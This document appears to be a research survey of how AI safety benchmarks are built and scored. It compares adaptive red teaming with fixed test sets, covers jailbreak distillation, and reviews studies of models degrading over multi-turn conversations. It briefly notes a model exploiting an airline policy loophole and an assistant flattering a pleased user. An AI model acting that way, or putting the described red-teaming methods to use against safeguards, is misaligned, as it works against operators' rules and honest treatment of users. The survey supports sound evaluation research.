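Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) created *HarmBench* to standardize research on automated red teaming, in which programs search for prompts that make a model misbehave. They had found at least nine incompatible ways of measuring success. Their benchmark contains 510 harmful behaviours that an attack should try to elicit from a model, and they designed it for breadth, comparability and robust scoring.

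Under older scoring methods, changing only how much text the model could generate altered the success rate of attacks by up to 30%, an effect earlier researchers had overlooked. Mazeika and colleagues therefore fixed the length at 512 tokens (word fragments) to make results comparable. However, this limit means the benchmark misses any failure that appears later in a long answer or in the reply to a follow-up question.

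They also made several passes through the candidates to remove or alter "dual-intent" behaviours, which people might request for good reasons or bad. A request for an encryption function, for example, could come from a security developer or from someone writing ransomware, and companies would not want their models to refuse it. This is sensible for a test that sends isolated requests, but it removes the cases in which whether the model should help depends on the rest of the conversation. If a user complains about a former employer at turn two and asks at turn six for code that locks every file on a network, a good assistant should connect the two, and no isolated request can test whether it does.

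HarmBench kept some context. Of its 510 behaviours, 100 come with a passage of background, such as a profile of a voter followed by a request for an email that would mislead her about election fraud. Attacks succeeded considerably more often on these than on the behaviours without background, which suggests that a benchmark without context would have made the models look safer. However, the two groups also differ in subject, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of context. The items with background were also more realistic as threats. One of the researchers could not accomplish any of a sample of 20 with an ordinary web search, but could accomplish about half of the samples from two older collections. Because all the background arrives with the request, even these items are closer to restated prompts than to conversations.

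### What published benchmarks contain

Reviews give a better idea of what is typical than these individual projects do. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) covers 144 public datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 88 used chat-style prompts such as questions and instructions, 24 used multiple-choice questions and 9 gave the model a text to complete. Very few contained natural interactions between users and models. About half were handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them. Reuse also increased. In 2024, 34 of the 59 new datasets took some or all of their material from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. An omission in an old dataset can therefore pass into several new ones.

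In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 capability and safety benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks. Only 23 included a comparison with results from a more realistic setting, although reviewers considered another 119 already realistic.

Neither review reports how many benchmarks are single-turn. Bean and colleagues did not include the question in their published codebook. Röttger and colleagues released a spreadsheet that records the unit of each dataset's entries, such as a conversation, which would allow at least a rough count. The January 2026 review *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* comes closest to a suitable classification because it records separately whether a benchmark is single-turn and whether its data are fixed. WMDP,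 a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, is both. EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations, has more than one turn, but its data are also fixed. A count of multi-turn benchmarks would include it even though nothing in it reacts to the tested model.

Researchers who build multi-turn tests often describe the rest of the field as single-turn, and they have an interest in doing so. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), which introduces a test of how much chatbots make themselves seem human, cites reviews from 2023 and 2024 for the claim that safety testing consisted largely of single-turn, static benchmarks. It adds that existing multi-turn tests mostly imitated users with malicious aims.

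That description is becoming outdated. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) identifies 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, that test the safety of agents that can use tools, run code or act in an environment. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), itself a multi-turn benchmark for agents, still calls tests of a model's responses "the most mature part of the landscape", but it also lists many other tests. It defines "multi-turn" to include agents working through many steps as well as dialogues, so an agent that makes thirty tool calls without hearing from a user would count.

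*DailySafe* (November 2026) is the best example of how a fixed, reusable benchmark can preserve context and capture interactive failures. Its user pursues the same harmless everyday task throughout, and new images can arrive at different turns. Whether the next step is safe depends on what the user has already done or on evidence that appears later. For example, an otherwise harmless cleaning tip could be dangerous if the user has already poured bleach into a bucket.

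So builders can convert such failures when they set out to, but developers may not run the resulting tests. Röttger and colleagues looked at the release documents of 29 leading models in July 2024 and found results on only 14 public safety datasets. The five most common all dated from 2020 or 2022, and two of them tested how models completed a piece of text, a format that chatbots had already made outdated. Developers may have adopted new benchmarks faster since then, but being better is evidently not enough for a new benchmark to replace an old one.

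### What automatic graders get wrong

At least 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed did some of their scoring by exact matching, an easy form of grading in which a program compares the answer with a stored one. Only 17.1% used a language model as a judge, and 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching can still detect an interactive failure that leaves a clear result, such as a total over £3,000, but not a failure in how the assistant treated the user along the way.

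Exact matching can also reject good answers. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce research results. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grader had marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team corrected these problems and gave the agent a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%. The grader accounted for only part of the 53-point increase, since the setup also changed, but the original score was a poor measure of the model's ability.

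A second case involved τ²-bench, one of the few benchmarks with a simulated user. The same model found a loophole in an airline's booking policy and used it to help the customer. It failed the item as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. The airline might disagree, and then two experts would not reach the same verdict either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a simpler mistake in its own benchmark. In several tasks, agents were told to reach a certain score but passed only if they exceeded it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

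A task with more turns can usually be completed acceptably in more ways, and a rigid grader is likely to reject more of them. A builder who sees many unfair failures among the long tasks may reasonably replace them with short ones.

Graders also pass answers that they should fail. Before choosing a grader for HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues tried existing ones on awkward cases, including replies that begin with a refusal and then do what the user asked, and found many of them unreliable. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, accepts a repair if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others, even if the repair is so long or convoluted that the software's maintainers would reject it.

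Anthropic suggests adding checks on code quality, but in practice tests for narrow behaviour tend to come first. For its own coding agent, the company began with tests for matters such as concision and file edits, and only later added tests for more complex behaviour such as over-engineering, where the agent builds far more than the task needs. Over-engineering was harder to grade but still got a test, so difficult grading can delay turning a finding into a test item without preventing it.

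### The missing record of discarded findings

Documents like these show which filters exist and sometimes how many items remained at the end, but they seldom show what was discarded. Ahmad and colleagues mention that a developer may disclose "select examples from red teaming that influenced decision making", which leaves out the examples that had no influence. The tests themselves are often secret too. Of the 16 model releases in which Röttger and colleagues found any safety results, 11 relied on undisclosed company data, and three of those reported nothing else. A company may therefore have excellent multi-turn tests that outsiders don't know about.

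Benchmark builders can also have good reasons to discard a finding. Ahmad and colleagues note that results from an early version of a model can become obsolete once the developer adds safeguards, and that publishing a working attack may help people misuse the system. A low keep rate for interactive failures would therefore not be enough to show bias, since developers might, for example, have repaired most of them before building the benchmark.

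A developer could settle much of this without publishing any dangerous prompts, by reporting how many findings of each kind its testers made, how many became test items, and why it dropped the rest.

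## Experiments comparing open-ended search with fixed test cases

Benchmark builders' records show which findings they filter out, but not how much a fixed test would have caught. To measure that, researchers can give the same system to testers who explore and testers who follow prepared tests, then count what each group finds. Software engineers ran such experiments with people long before anyone ran them with language models.

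### Human testers with and without test cases

Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius ran one of the first in 2007. Their 79 master's students tested jEdit, an open-source text editor in which the researchers had planted extra defects. Each student explored one set of features for 90 minutes and spent another 90 minutes on a different set, following test cases that he or she had written beforehand. The students found slightly more defects by exploring, but the difference could easily have been chance, according to Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*

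*An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) reports a far more lopsided result with the same editor. Of the 70 testers, the half who explored found 292 defects, and the half who used test cases found 64 (or 62, by the paper's own breakdowns).

| Experiment | Testers | Time allowed | Defects per tester, exploring | Defects per tester, with test cases |
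|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2007 | 79 students, each using both methods | 90 minutes per method, plus unlimited time beforehand to write test cases | 7.04 | 6.37 |
| Afzal and colleagues | 46 students and 24 professionals, each using one method | 90 minutes, including writing any test cases | 8.34 | 1.83 |
| Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013 | 51 students, each using both methods | No limit | 5.47 | 6.06 |

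The most likely reason for the gap is that the two experiments counted time differently. The students in 2007 spent an average of seven hours writing their test cases before the 90-minute session began. In the later experiment, the 90 minutes included writing the test cases, which left those testers much less time for testing. Afzal and colleagues give this explanation and conclude that the two results are consistent, with exploratory testing finding more defects per hour of total work in both.

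Explorers don't necessarily notice things that prepared tests miss. When Itkonen and Mäntylä repeated their experiment without a time limit, students did slightly better with test cases, though again the difference could have been chance. Using test cases took 19.5 hours per student, against 4.6 for exploring. As a group, the students found 40 different defects by exploring and 44 with test cases, out of 46 in total, so 38 were found both ways. This is good evidence against assuming that fixed tests miss whole classes of fault, at least when dozens of people each write their own.

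One result hints in the other direction. Afzal and colleagues sorted the defects by how many inputs or conditions were needed to trigger them, which is about as close as these experiments come to studying interactive failures. About 35% of the defects found by explorers needed two or more, compared with 21% of those found with test cases. Explorers found 30 defects that needed three or more, while testers using test cases found 2. But this gap may only reflect that people who are short of time write the easy test cases first, and the 2007 experiment found no significant difference in the types of defect.

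These experiments probably understate what an automated benchmark would miss. Students ran their test cases by hand and could report anything odd on the screen, whereas an automatic grader checks only what its rule covers. The students also wrote their tests for a specific program, while a benchmark has to work on systems that did not exist when it was written. On the other hand, nobody reran the test cases, so the experiments did not measure the benefit of reuse. Seven hours is a lot of work for a single session, but little per run if a team reruns the tests after each of the next fifty changes.

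### Adaptive and fixed tests of AI models

In experiments on AI systems, a language model usually takes the tester's place. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research compared adaptive testing with replay of a fixed set of prompts. They collected 4,090 test cases from public benchmarks, security frameworks and their own work. For the replay, they sent these prompts unchanged to the model under test. For the adaptive search, one model wrote new tests, often starting from the same cases, and another judged each reply. The system used those verdicts to decide what to test next. The same judge scored both conditions.

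Adaptive search produced a higher failure rate than replay for every model tested with both methods. The gap was widest for agents with simulated tools, where replay produced almost no failures and adaptive search produced many. A model's safe reply to a benchmark prompt is therefore weak evidence that it will respond safely to variations of that prompt.

However, the two failure rates don't measure the same thing, because the adaptive system deliberately returns to areas where it has found failures. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered each risk category once and produced no failures. The thirteenth produced one, and 58 of the 87 tests after the first 12 went to the two weakest categories. Zhang, Lv and colleagues therefore warn against treating the failure rate from such a search as the rate users would experience.

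The mix of tests changed too. One group of stored cases, drawn from HarmBench and two similar benchmarks, mainly tests whether a model goes along with harmful requests. The adaptive tests built on them also covered false claims, excessive refusals and what the models said about their own identity, and some of the highest failure rates were in those areas. Both methods produced scores for all seven models on three abilities, which allows 21 comparisons of average risk. Average risk was higher under replay in eight of them. Some of the overall advantage of adaptive search on these cases may therefore come from testing different things, just as the benchmark scores in the selection formula changed with the mix of items.

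*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) found that three leading models failed in at most 1% of security tests when only the first round counted, but in about 8% to 17% when a tester model could adapt over up to fifteen rounds. The tester remembered every round, but the tested model started each one with no memory of the others. Most of the text tests in CART likewise consisted of one message and one reply. These experiments therefore measure what a tester gains by learning from earlier results, but reveal little about failures that build up within a conversation, including conversations without an adversary.

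When Jain and colleagues let the tested models see the earlier rounds, the tester succeeded in 17 of 54 runs instead of 31. A long history can evidently help a model notice that something is wrong. A benchmark that removed the history from those cases would have made the models look worse than they were.

### Equal numbers of attempts

Fifteen rounds also give a tester fifteen chances to find a failure. If a model fails 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in fifteen attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. That is within the range that Jain and colleagues reported for adaptive testing, so repetition alone could in principle explain most of the increase.

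*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting successes differently for different methods can badly distort published results. It examines a study that credited one red-teaming method with an 89% success rate and an older method with 31%. The first method had 392 attempts at each request, and the request counted as a success if any of them worked. The older method was scored on a single final output. With 392 independent attempts, even a request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

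A fair comparison gives both testers the same number of attempts but lets only one learn from earlier attempts. Jain and colleagues ran this comparison on three of their scenarios, with up to fifteen attempts per run. The tester that could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while the tester that could see neither succeeded in none. Repeated attempts alone therefore do not explain the first tester's success in these scenarios.

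The experiment was small, though, and the benefit depended heavily on which model did the testing. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 11 of the 13 successes and GPT-5.4 for the other two, although each had 18 runs. Jain and colleagues also chose the scenarios, so learning might not help as much in the other eighteen.

CART avoids the simplest version of the problem because its researchers counted failures per test instead of asking whether any attempt succeeded. But they did not isolate the value of feedback by running a control in which the same model rewrites the same stored cases without seeing any results. New wording alone might have produced much of the gain. Zhang, Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not separate the contributions of the system's parts, and they suggest a future comparison with randomly expanded test sets under matched budgets.

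*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, recommends that evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance and report results at several attempt limits. Readers could then see how quickly failures accumulate, and nobody could pick the most flattering limit afterwards.

### Stored findings on other models

Jain and colleagues tested whether failures found by an adaptive tester could be reproduced by replaying its messages. They replayed the stored messages from 62 successful runs three times against each of the three models. The replays succeeded in 67% of trials on the model where the tester had found the failure, but in only 12% of trials on the other two.

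Converting these items into test cases removed no earlier conversation, because the tested model had never been given any. The failures were largely specific to one model and would have transferred poorly to others, however carefully they were stored. Even on the original model, a third of the trials showed no failure although nothing had been fixed, so a developer who ran an item only once after a change could easily mistake a passing result for a successful fix.

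For comparisons between models, it matters a great deal where the items came from. The table gives the share of replays that succeeded.

| Model on which the tester found the failures | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 69% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 5% | 74% |

A benchmark made from either Claude's or Gemini's failures would rank the source model last. Mixing failures from different models doesn't remove this bias if some models contribute more than others, and here 38 of the 62 runs came from Gemini. One remedy is to score each model only on failures found in the others. By this measure, the replays succeeded in 2.7% of trials on Claude, 7.3% on GPT-5.4 and 40.3% on Gemini, so Gemini still did worst.

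These three models come from different companies. Jain and colleagues did not compare successive versions of the same model, which is the comparison that matters for a regression suite. A new version might share more of its predecessor's faults than another company's model would.

### A fixed set built from adaptive tests

A benchmark builder can also choose findings that transfer across models. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) do this in *Jailbreak Distillation* with a method called JBDistill. They began with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and ran existing automated red-teaming methods on four small open models to produce a large pool of candidate prompts. They then tried the candidates on all four models and built fixed sets of 500, favouring prompts that had worked on the most models. They tested these sets on ten models that they had not used to build them.

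They judged each set by its effectiveness, the average failure rate it produced, and its separability, the share of model pairs whose failure rates had non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals. They also recorded how many of the 200 original requests were still represented.

| Test set | Effectiveness | Separability | Original requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.4% | 75.6% | 100% |
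| Single-turn, chosen at random from the pool | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| Single-turn, prompts that worked on the most models | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Single-turn, best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |
| Multi-turn, a combination of both rules | 78.1% | 80.0% | 100% |

Adaptive testing on four small models produced a fixed set of test cases that larger and newer models failed about four times in five. This is the strongest evidence that exploratory testing can be turned into a useful benchmark. It shows that the low transfer rate Jain and colleagues found does not apply to all stored findings, although the two studies differ too much to compare directly.

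The set also passed several checks for bias towards the models used to build it. When the researchers rebuilt it without any Llama models, the failure rate of a larger Llama model changed only from 93.8% to 93.6%. Leaving out the Gemma model had similarly small effects on two other Gemma models. The researchers also built a replacement set with none of the original prompts, and it ranked the ten models in much the same order (a Kendall correlation of 0.82). If a set's prompts leaked into training data, a builder could therefore retire it and make another.

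The multi-turn version uses frozen histories, since each item includes the replies of the small model on which the search was run. For one of the multi-turn methods, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues swapped the histories among the four small models and found no notable difference between a model's own history and another's. Frozen histories therefore need not introduce a large bias, at least among models of similar size facing an adversary with a fixed aim.

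The table also shows that the most effective set was the worst at separating models. When nearly every prompt works on nearly every model, the models' scores bunch together as they do on a saturated benchmark, but at the failing end. Selection also dropped 45 of the 200 original requests from that set, although nobody had decided to exclude them. Choosing the best prompts for each request in turn restored all 200 and separated more models, but the resulting set was modestly less effective. Builders can therefore limit some kinds of omission by setting quotas.

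A quota of this kind would not recover a failure that occurs in only one model, because the selection rules favour prompts that work on several. A high failure rate also does not show that the items represent the whole original pool. All of them came from automated methods and began with a plainly harmful request, so a judge could decide fairly easily whether the model had complied. There would have been no such request to start from in the case of the assistant that grew more flattering as its user sounded pleased.

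One other held-out model, a variant of Llama 3, failed on only 7% of the most effective set. It may be much safer than the rest, or it may resist only the methods that produced those prompts. Finding out which would require testing it adaptively. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues therefore say that their method complements red teaming rather than replacing it.

### How much depends on the tester

Adaptive testing has its own serious weakness, because different testers can get very different results from the same system. Zhang, Lv and colleagues tested one model, Kimi K2.6, with every combination of seven testers and seven judges, and the failure rate ranged from 8% to 77%. When the same seven judges scored replies to the stored prompts, the rate ranged only from 0% to 5.5%. Replay found far fewer failures, but its results barely depended on which judge scored the replies.

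Most of the variation came from the model that wrote the tests. GPT-5.5 averaged a 58% failure rate as a tester, while no other model averaged more than 26%. The judge also mattered because its verdicts guided the search. With GPT-5.5 writing the tests, the rate was 28% when Claude Opus 4.8 judged and 77% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. These differences persisted in longer runs, even though each rate had settled to within 1.5 percentage points over the last quarter of its run. A team that saw only its own steady result could reasonably believe it had measured something about Kimi. The researchers ran each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

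A tester's instructions can matter as much as the choice of tester. In one of Jain and colleagues' experiments, the tester succeeded in 31 of 54 runs when its instructions correctly described the tested model as having no memory of earlier rounds. When the instructions were written as if the model would remember those rounds, the tester succeeded in only 2 of 54 runs against the same models.

Against each of the three tested models, three testers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single tester, but they also made three times as many attempts, so this comparison has the same confound as before. All three may also miss some approaches, because tester models refuse to try certain things that a human red team would try.

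Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a more modest use for much red teaming, as a kind of "existence proof". One verified failure shows that the system can fail in that way, no matter who found it or how many attempts it took. Finding no failures, however, does not show that the system cannot fail. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, the main scoring rule detected no failures in 45 runs, while a broader rule detected 24. Some of those were harmless repetitions of the tester's own words, but the researchers also found that their main rule could miss real disclosures.

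Even with a perfect grader, finding no failures in a small sample is weak evidence of a low failure rate. Jain and colleagues calculate that no failures in five runs is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 43%, and no failures in sixty runs with a rate as high as 6%. Those limits apply only to the tester and the fifteen rounds used in the experiment, and the number of successes was still rising when the rounds ended.

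## Experiments comparing one complete prompt with a conversation

Most of the experiments on adaptive testing gave the tested model no earlier conversation as context. Researchers can measure how a conversation affects a model's performance by giving it the same task twice, once with everything in one message (a restated prompt) and once spread over several turns. A benchmark made of restated prompts will miss any failure that appears only in the conversation.

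### Splitting a question into pieces

Most work of this kind builds on *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. For example, one school maths problem asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that the fight is with his sister, that he can make 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and, finally, that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

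After the fourth message, three hours is a sensible answer. But melting cuts Jay's output to 12 an hour, so the right answer is five hours. An assistant that has already worked out three hours must correct it.

The first piece always gives the user's general aim, and the others can come in any order. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It sees all the pieces and reveals at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fits the conversation so far and wording it naturally. Nobody tells the tested model that the request is incomplete. Whenever the model offers an answer, the system extracts and scores it, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out.

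The researchers compared these conversations with the original instruction and with a control, a single message that listed all the pieces as bullet points. The control matters because splitting an instruction also rewords it and might lose some information, in which case the model would do badly on the list too. The list and the conversation contain the same facts in nearly the same words, so if a model succeeds with the list but fails in the conversation, the difference must come from how the facts were presented.

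This procedure turns single prompts into conversations, which is the reverse of what a benchmark builder does with a tester's finding. The TurnFlow benchmark, for example, collapses conversations into single prompts. Every task that Laban and colleagues used already had a complete prompt and a scoring rule. Their experiment can therefore show that single-prompt scores miss failures, but not that benchmark builders dropped failures that testers had found, since no testers were involved.

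### The size of the drop

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks, with 90 to 120 instructions for each task. They ran every instruction ten times per model in each condition, which produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations and cost about $5,000. Every model did worse in conversation on every task, except that the score of Cohere's Command A for writing table captions barely changed.

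The averages below come from the scores in the paper, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one list | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Calls to software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Maths problems | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries of documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Performance on the list averaged 95.1% of performance on the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The rewording mattered more for the smallest models, which kept only 86–92% of their performance. The researchers had discarded any instruction whose list scored below 80% of the original in trial runs, so the high average is partly a result of selection and doesn't show that splitting is always harmless. The comparison between the list and the conversation is still valid.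 On database queries, for example, the models lost 7 points with the list and another 45 in the conversation.

Laban and colleagues give two figures for the overall drop that look inconsistent. They report a fall from 90% to 65% in the introduction, which is 25 percentage points or 28% of the starting score, but a drop of 39% in the abstract. The 39% is the average of the percentage losses for each model on each task. Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 11.6 to 1.6 on summaries, for instance, is only ten points but counts as an 86% loss. The 90% and 65% are closest to the results for maths. They cannot be plain averages over all six tasks, which are about 67 and 40.

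The scoring favours the conversation, because a model gets only one attempt at a single prompt but can answer at every turn of a conversation and is scored on its best answer. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) add that a model might earn credit for a lucky early guess or for memorising the benchmark question. They think the loss with real users is probably larger, because their simulated user is cooperative and always supplies everything the model needs. Whether it is larger depends on how real users behave, which cannot be determined from a simulation.

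### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer do some tasks, or that it does them less consistently. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues calculated two more figures from the ten runs of each instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly how well the model does on a good run. Unreliability is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

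A model's average score can fall from 90% to 60% because it has lost aptitude or because it has become unreliable. If it has lost aptitude, it might solve six problems out of ten on every run and never solve the other four. If it has become unreliable, it might still be able to solve nine of the ten, but succeed on each in only about two runs out of three.

Moving from the original instructions to conversations reduced reliability much more than aptitude. Average aptitude fell by about 15%, from 76 points to 65, while average unreliability rose by 112%, from 23.5 points to just under 50. Models that did well on complete prompts were also more consistent on them, but in conversation strong and weak models were about equally unreliable.

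However, aptitude is a generous measure. When a task can only be passed or failed, a model needs only two passes in ten runs to get full marks. A model that used to solve a problem every time and now solves it three times in ten would show no loss of aptitude, though most users would consider it worse.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, may not give steady results to a developer who reruns stored conversations. Lowering it from the usual 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o's unreliability on the original instructions from 17.8 points to 2.8. In conversation, unreliability was still about 30 points, even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. Language models are not perfectly repeatable even at that setting, and a one-word difference in an early reply can change everything that follows.

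### Why models get lost

Laban and colleagues also had two models translate a ten-sentence German document, and the models did about equally well whether they received the whole text at once or two more sentences per turn. New sentences add to a translation without changing the earlier ones, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer. In a smaller experiment with 31 fairly complex instructions, where new information did affect the whole answer, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when an instruction was split across just two messages.

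The conversations suggested several causes. Models tended to answer too early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on their own wrong answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns.

In another of the researchers' tests, the simulated user ended a failed conversation by repeating all the pieces in one message and asking the model to try again. Across four tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average from 59% to 77%. GPT-4o scored 91% when given the same pieces in a list with no conversation before it. A complete prompt therefore tests something different when it follows a failed conversation, and a benchmark that removes the conversation will make the model look better.

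In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the drop in scores in conversations comes from the model's own replies. They took finished conversations from the same kind of experiment, replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, while complete prompts scored about 0.19 higher than conversations on average. The model's earlier replies therefore explain only a small part of the average loss.

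That small average combined large effects in both directions. On the pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failures became passes, but 195 of 1,329 passes became failures. Calls to software tools improved a great deal, while code got worse, presumably because the earlier replies contained useful drafts. Some replies might have changed anyway when the model wrote them again, but in 40 selected conversations with one model, replacing the earlier replies raised the score by 0.36 more than regenerating only the last reply.

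The same researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, although most individual replacements changed nothing. A benchmark builder could use this method to find which part of a stored conversation affects the result. The 64% probably overstates how often a single reply caused the failure, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and repeating a replacement did not always have the same effect.

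### Newer models and better training

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onwards and found that the average loss fell from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks because the article describes the new loss as relative to the list of pieces, while the original 39% was relative to the original instruction. Measured against the list, the earlier loss would have been roughly 36%.

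The September 2026 experiment by Li, Li and colleagues allows a more direct comparison between old and new models.

| Model | Points lost in conversation (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

GPT-5.6 Luna lost less than the much older GPT-4o, but still a good deal. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete prompts but did not have the smallest loss, so a ranking by single-prompt scores would not identify the model that loses least in conversation. These figures are not comparable with the earlier 39%, because Li, Li and colleagues scored only the last reply and measured the loss in points. Companies have also released stronger models since, and their gap may be different.

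Training can remove most of the gap, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained models to wait or ask for missing details instead of guessing. They then ran two copies of the same model, one that received all the pieces in a list and one that received them in conversation. Training pushed the second copy's final answer towards the first's, without using answers from a stronger model.

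On maths problems, this recovered 75–100% of the loss in five open models with between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Llama-3.1-8B's score in conversation, for example, rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, compared with 71.5% when the untrained model was given the list. This is strong evidence that these models could already do the tasks and had mainly been handling the conversation badly. The smallest model improved in conversation but scored 7.6 points lower on the list.

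One training result supports the theoretical argument that a stored history is specific to the model that wrote it. Llama-3.1-8B reached 71.7% when the second stage of training used conversations containing its own replies, but only 60% when the researchers filled the earlier turns with ready-made replies.

In *SeDT*, Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) improved the results of three older models on three tasks without retraining the models. They labelled each of the user's messages with an estimate of its relevance.

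A high score after such training does not mean that a model handles conversations well in general. Chen, Wu and Leskovec made their training conversations with the same splitting procedure as the test, using different questions from the same maths benchmark. With a little extra training, the models also improved on database queries and tool calls. But the simulated user's goal stayed the same throughout each conversation and, except in a small additional test, the user never made a correction. A model could learn to wait for the fifth snowball fact and still overspend on the work retreat, where the assistant had all the information it needed at turn nine but ignored the limit.

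### Breaking code that used to work

In the snowball problem, the model has to bring scattered facts together. In programming, a user may ask for changes to code that already works, so the model also has to avoid breaking it. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 542 short programming tasks and six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

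Each conversation had eight turns. The model first wrote a function, then had to add checks for invalid input, accept more types of input, add caching (storing results for reuse) and make four further changes. The user turns were replayed, but they still made sense whatever the model answered, because a request to add caching, for example, works with almost any version of the function.

After every turn, the researchers reran the benchmark's original tests, with minor adjustments once the function became part of a class. Depending on the model, the code for 40–73% of tasks lost some correct behaviour between the first turn and the last. GPT-4o's average pass rate fell from 90.2% to 72.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 76.1% to 31.6%. Most models had their largest losses when they added input checks or changed the code to accept new types of input.

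This study measures the effect of conversation less cleanly than the experiment by Laban and colleagues, because it compares the first turn with the eighth, when the program has to do much more. Some of the loss may come from the harder task, since a single prompt containing all eight requirements might also have produced faulty code. The causes of failure support this explanation. Four of the researchers classified 384 failures and attributed 56% to conflicts between new code and earlier requirements, but only 21% to the model losing track of context.

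Even so, a test that only checked whether the model had carried out the latest request could miss much of this damage. Ma and colleagues found that rerunning the original tests during the conversation also helped repair it. When a change lowered the pass rate, they gave the model the last working version and one more try. DeepSeek-V3's final pass rate rose from 75.8% to 87.9%, and Llama's from 31.6% to 47.3%. The same tests triggered the retries and determined the final scores, which may make the method look better than it is. But the fixed tests were useful in a changing conversation because Ma and colleagues ran them at every turn.

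### When rewording matters

In the original experiment, assistants did almost as well with the list of pieces as with the original instruction. That can change when an assistant has to search for information before answering, because the wording of a request affects what the search finds.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split up 750 questions that each required facts from more than one document. They ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, using seven search methods and a setting with no search. When the search used all the user's messages so far, answers scored 11.7% lower on average in conversation than with the original question. Unreliability rose by 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while aptitude fell by only 1.9.

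The researchers divided the total loss into two parts. The difference in score between the original question and the list is the loss from rewording, and the difference between the list and the conversation is the loss from spreading the pieces over turns. The table shows both for some of the search methods, in points out of 100.

| Search method | Lost to rewording | Lost over turns | Total loss |
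|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches keywords) | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense (matches similar meanings) | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG (follows links between named things) | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Restated prompts usually hide failures in these experiments, but with keyword search, the models did better in conversation than with the list. The list was a poor search query, while a conversation gave the system several chances to search and find what it had missed. Turning such a conversation into a list of facts for a benchmark could therefore make the assistant look worse than it was.

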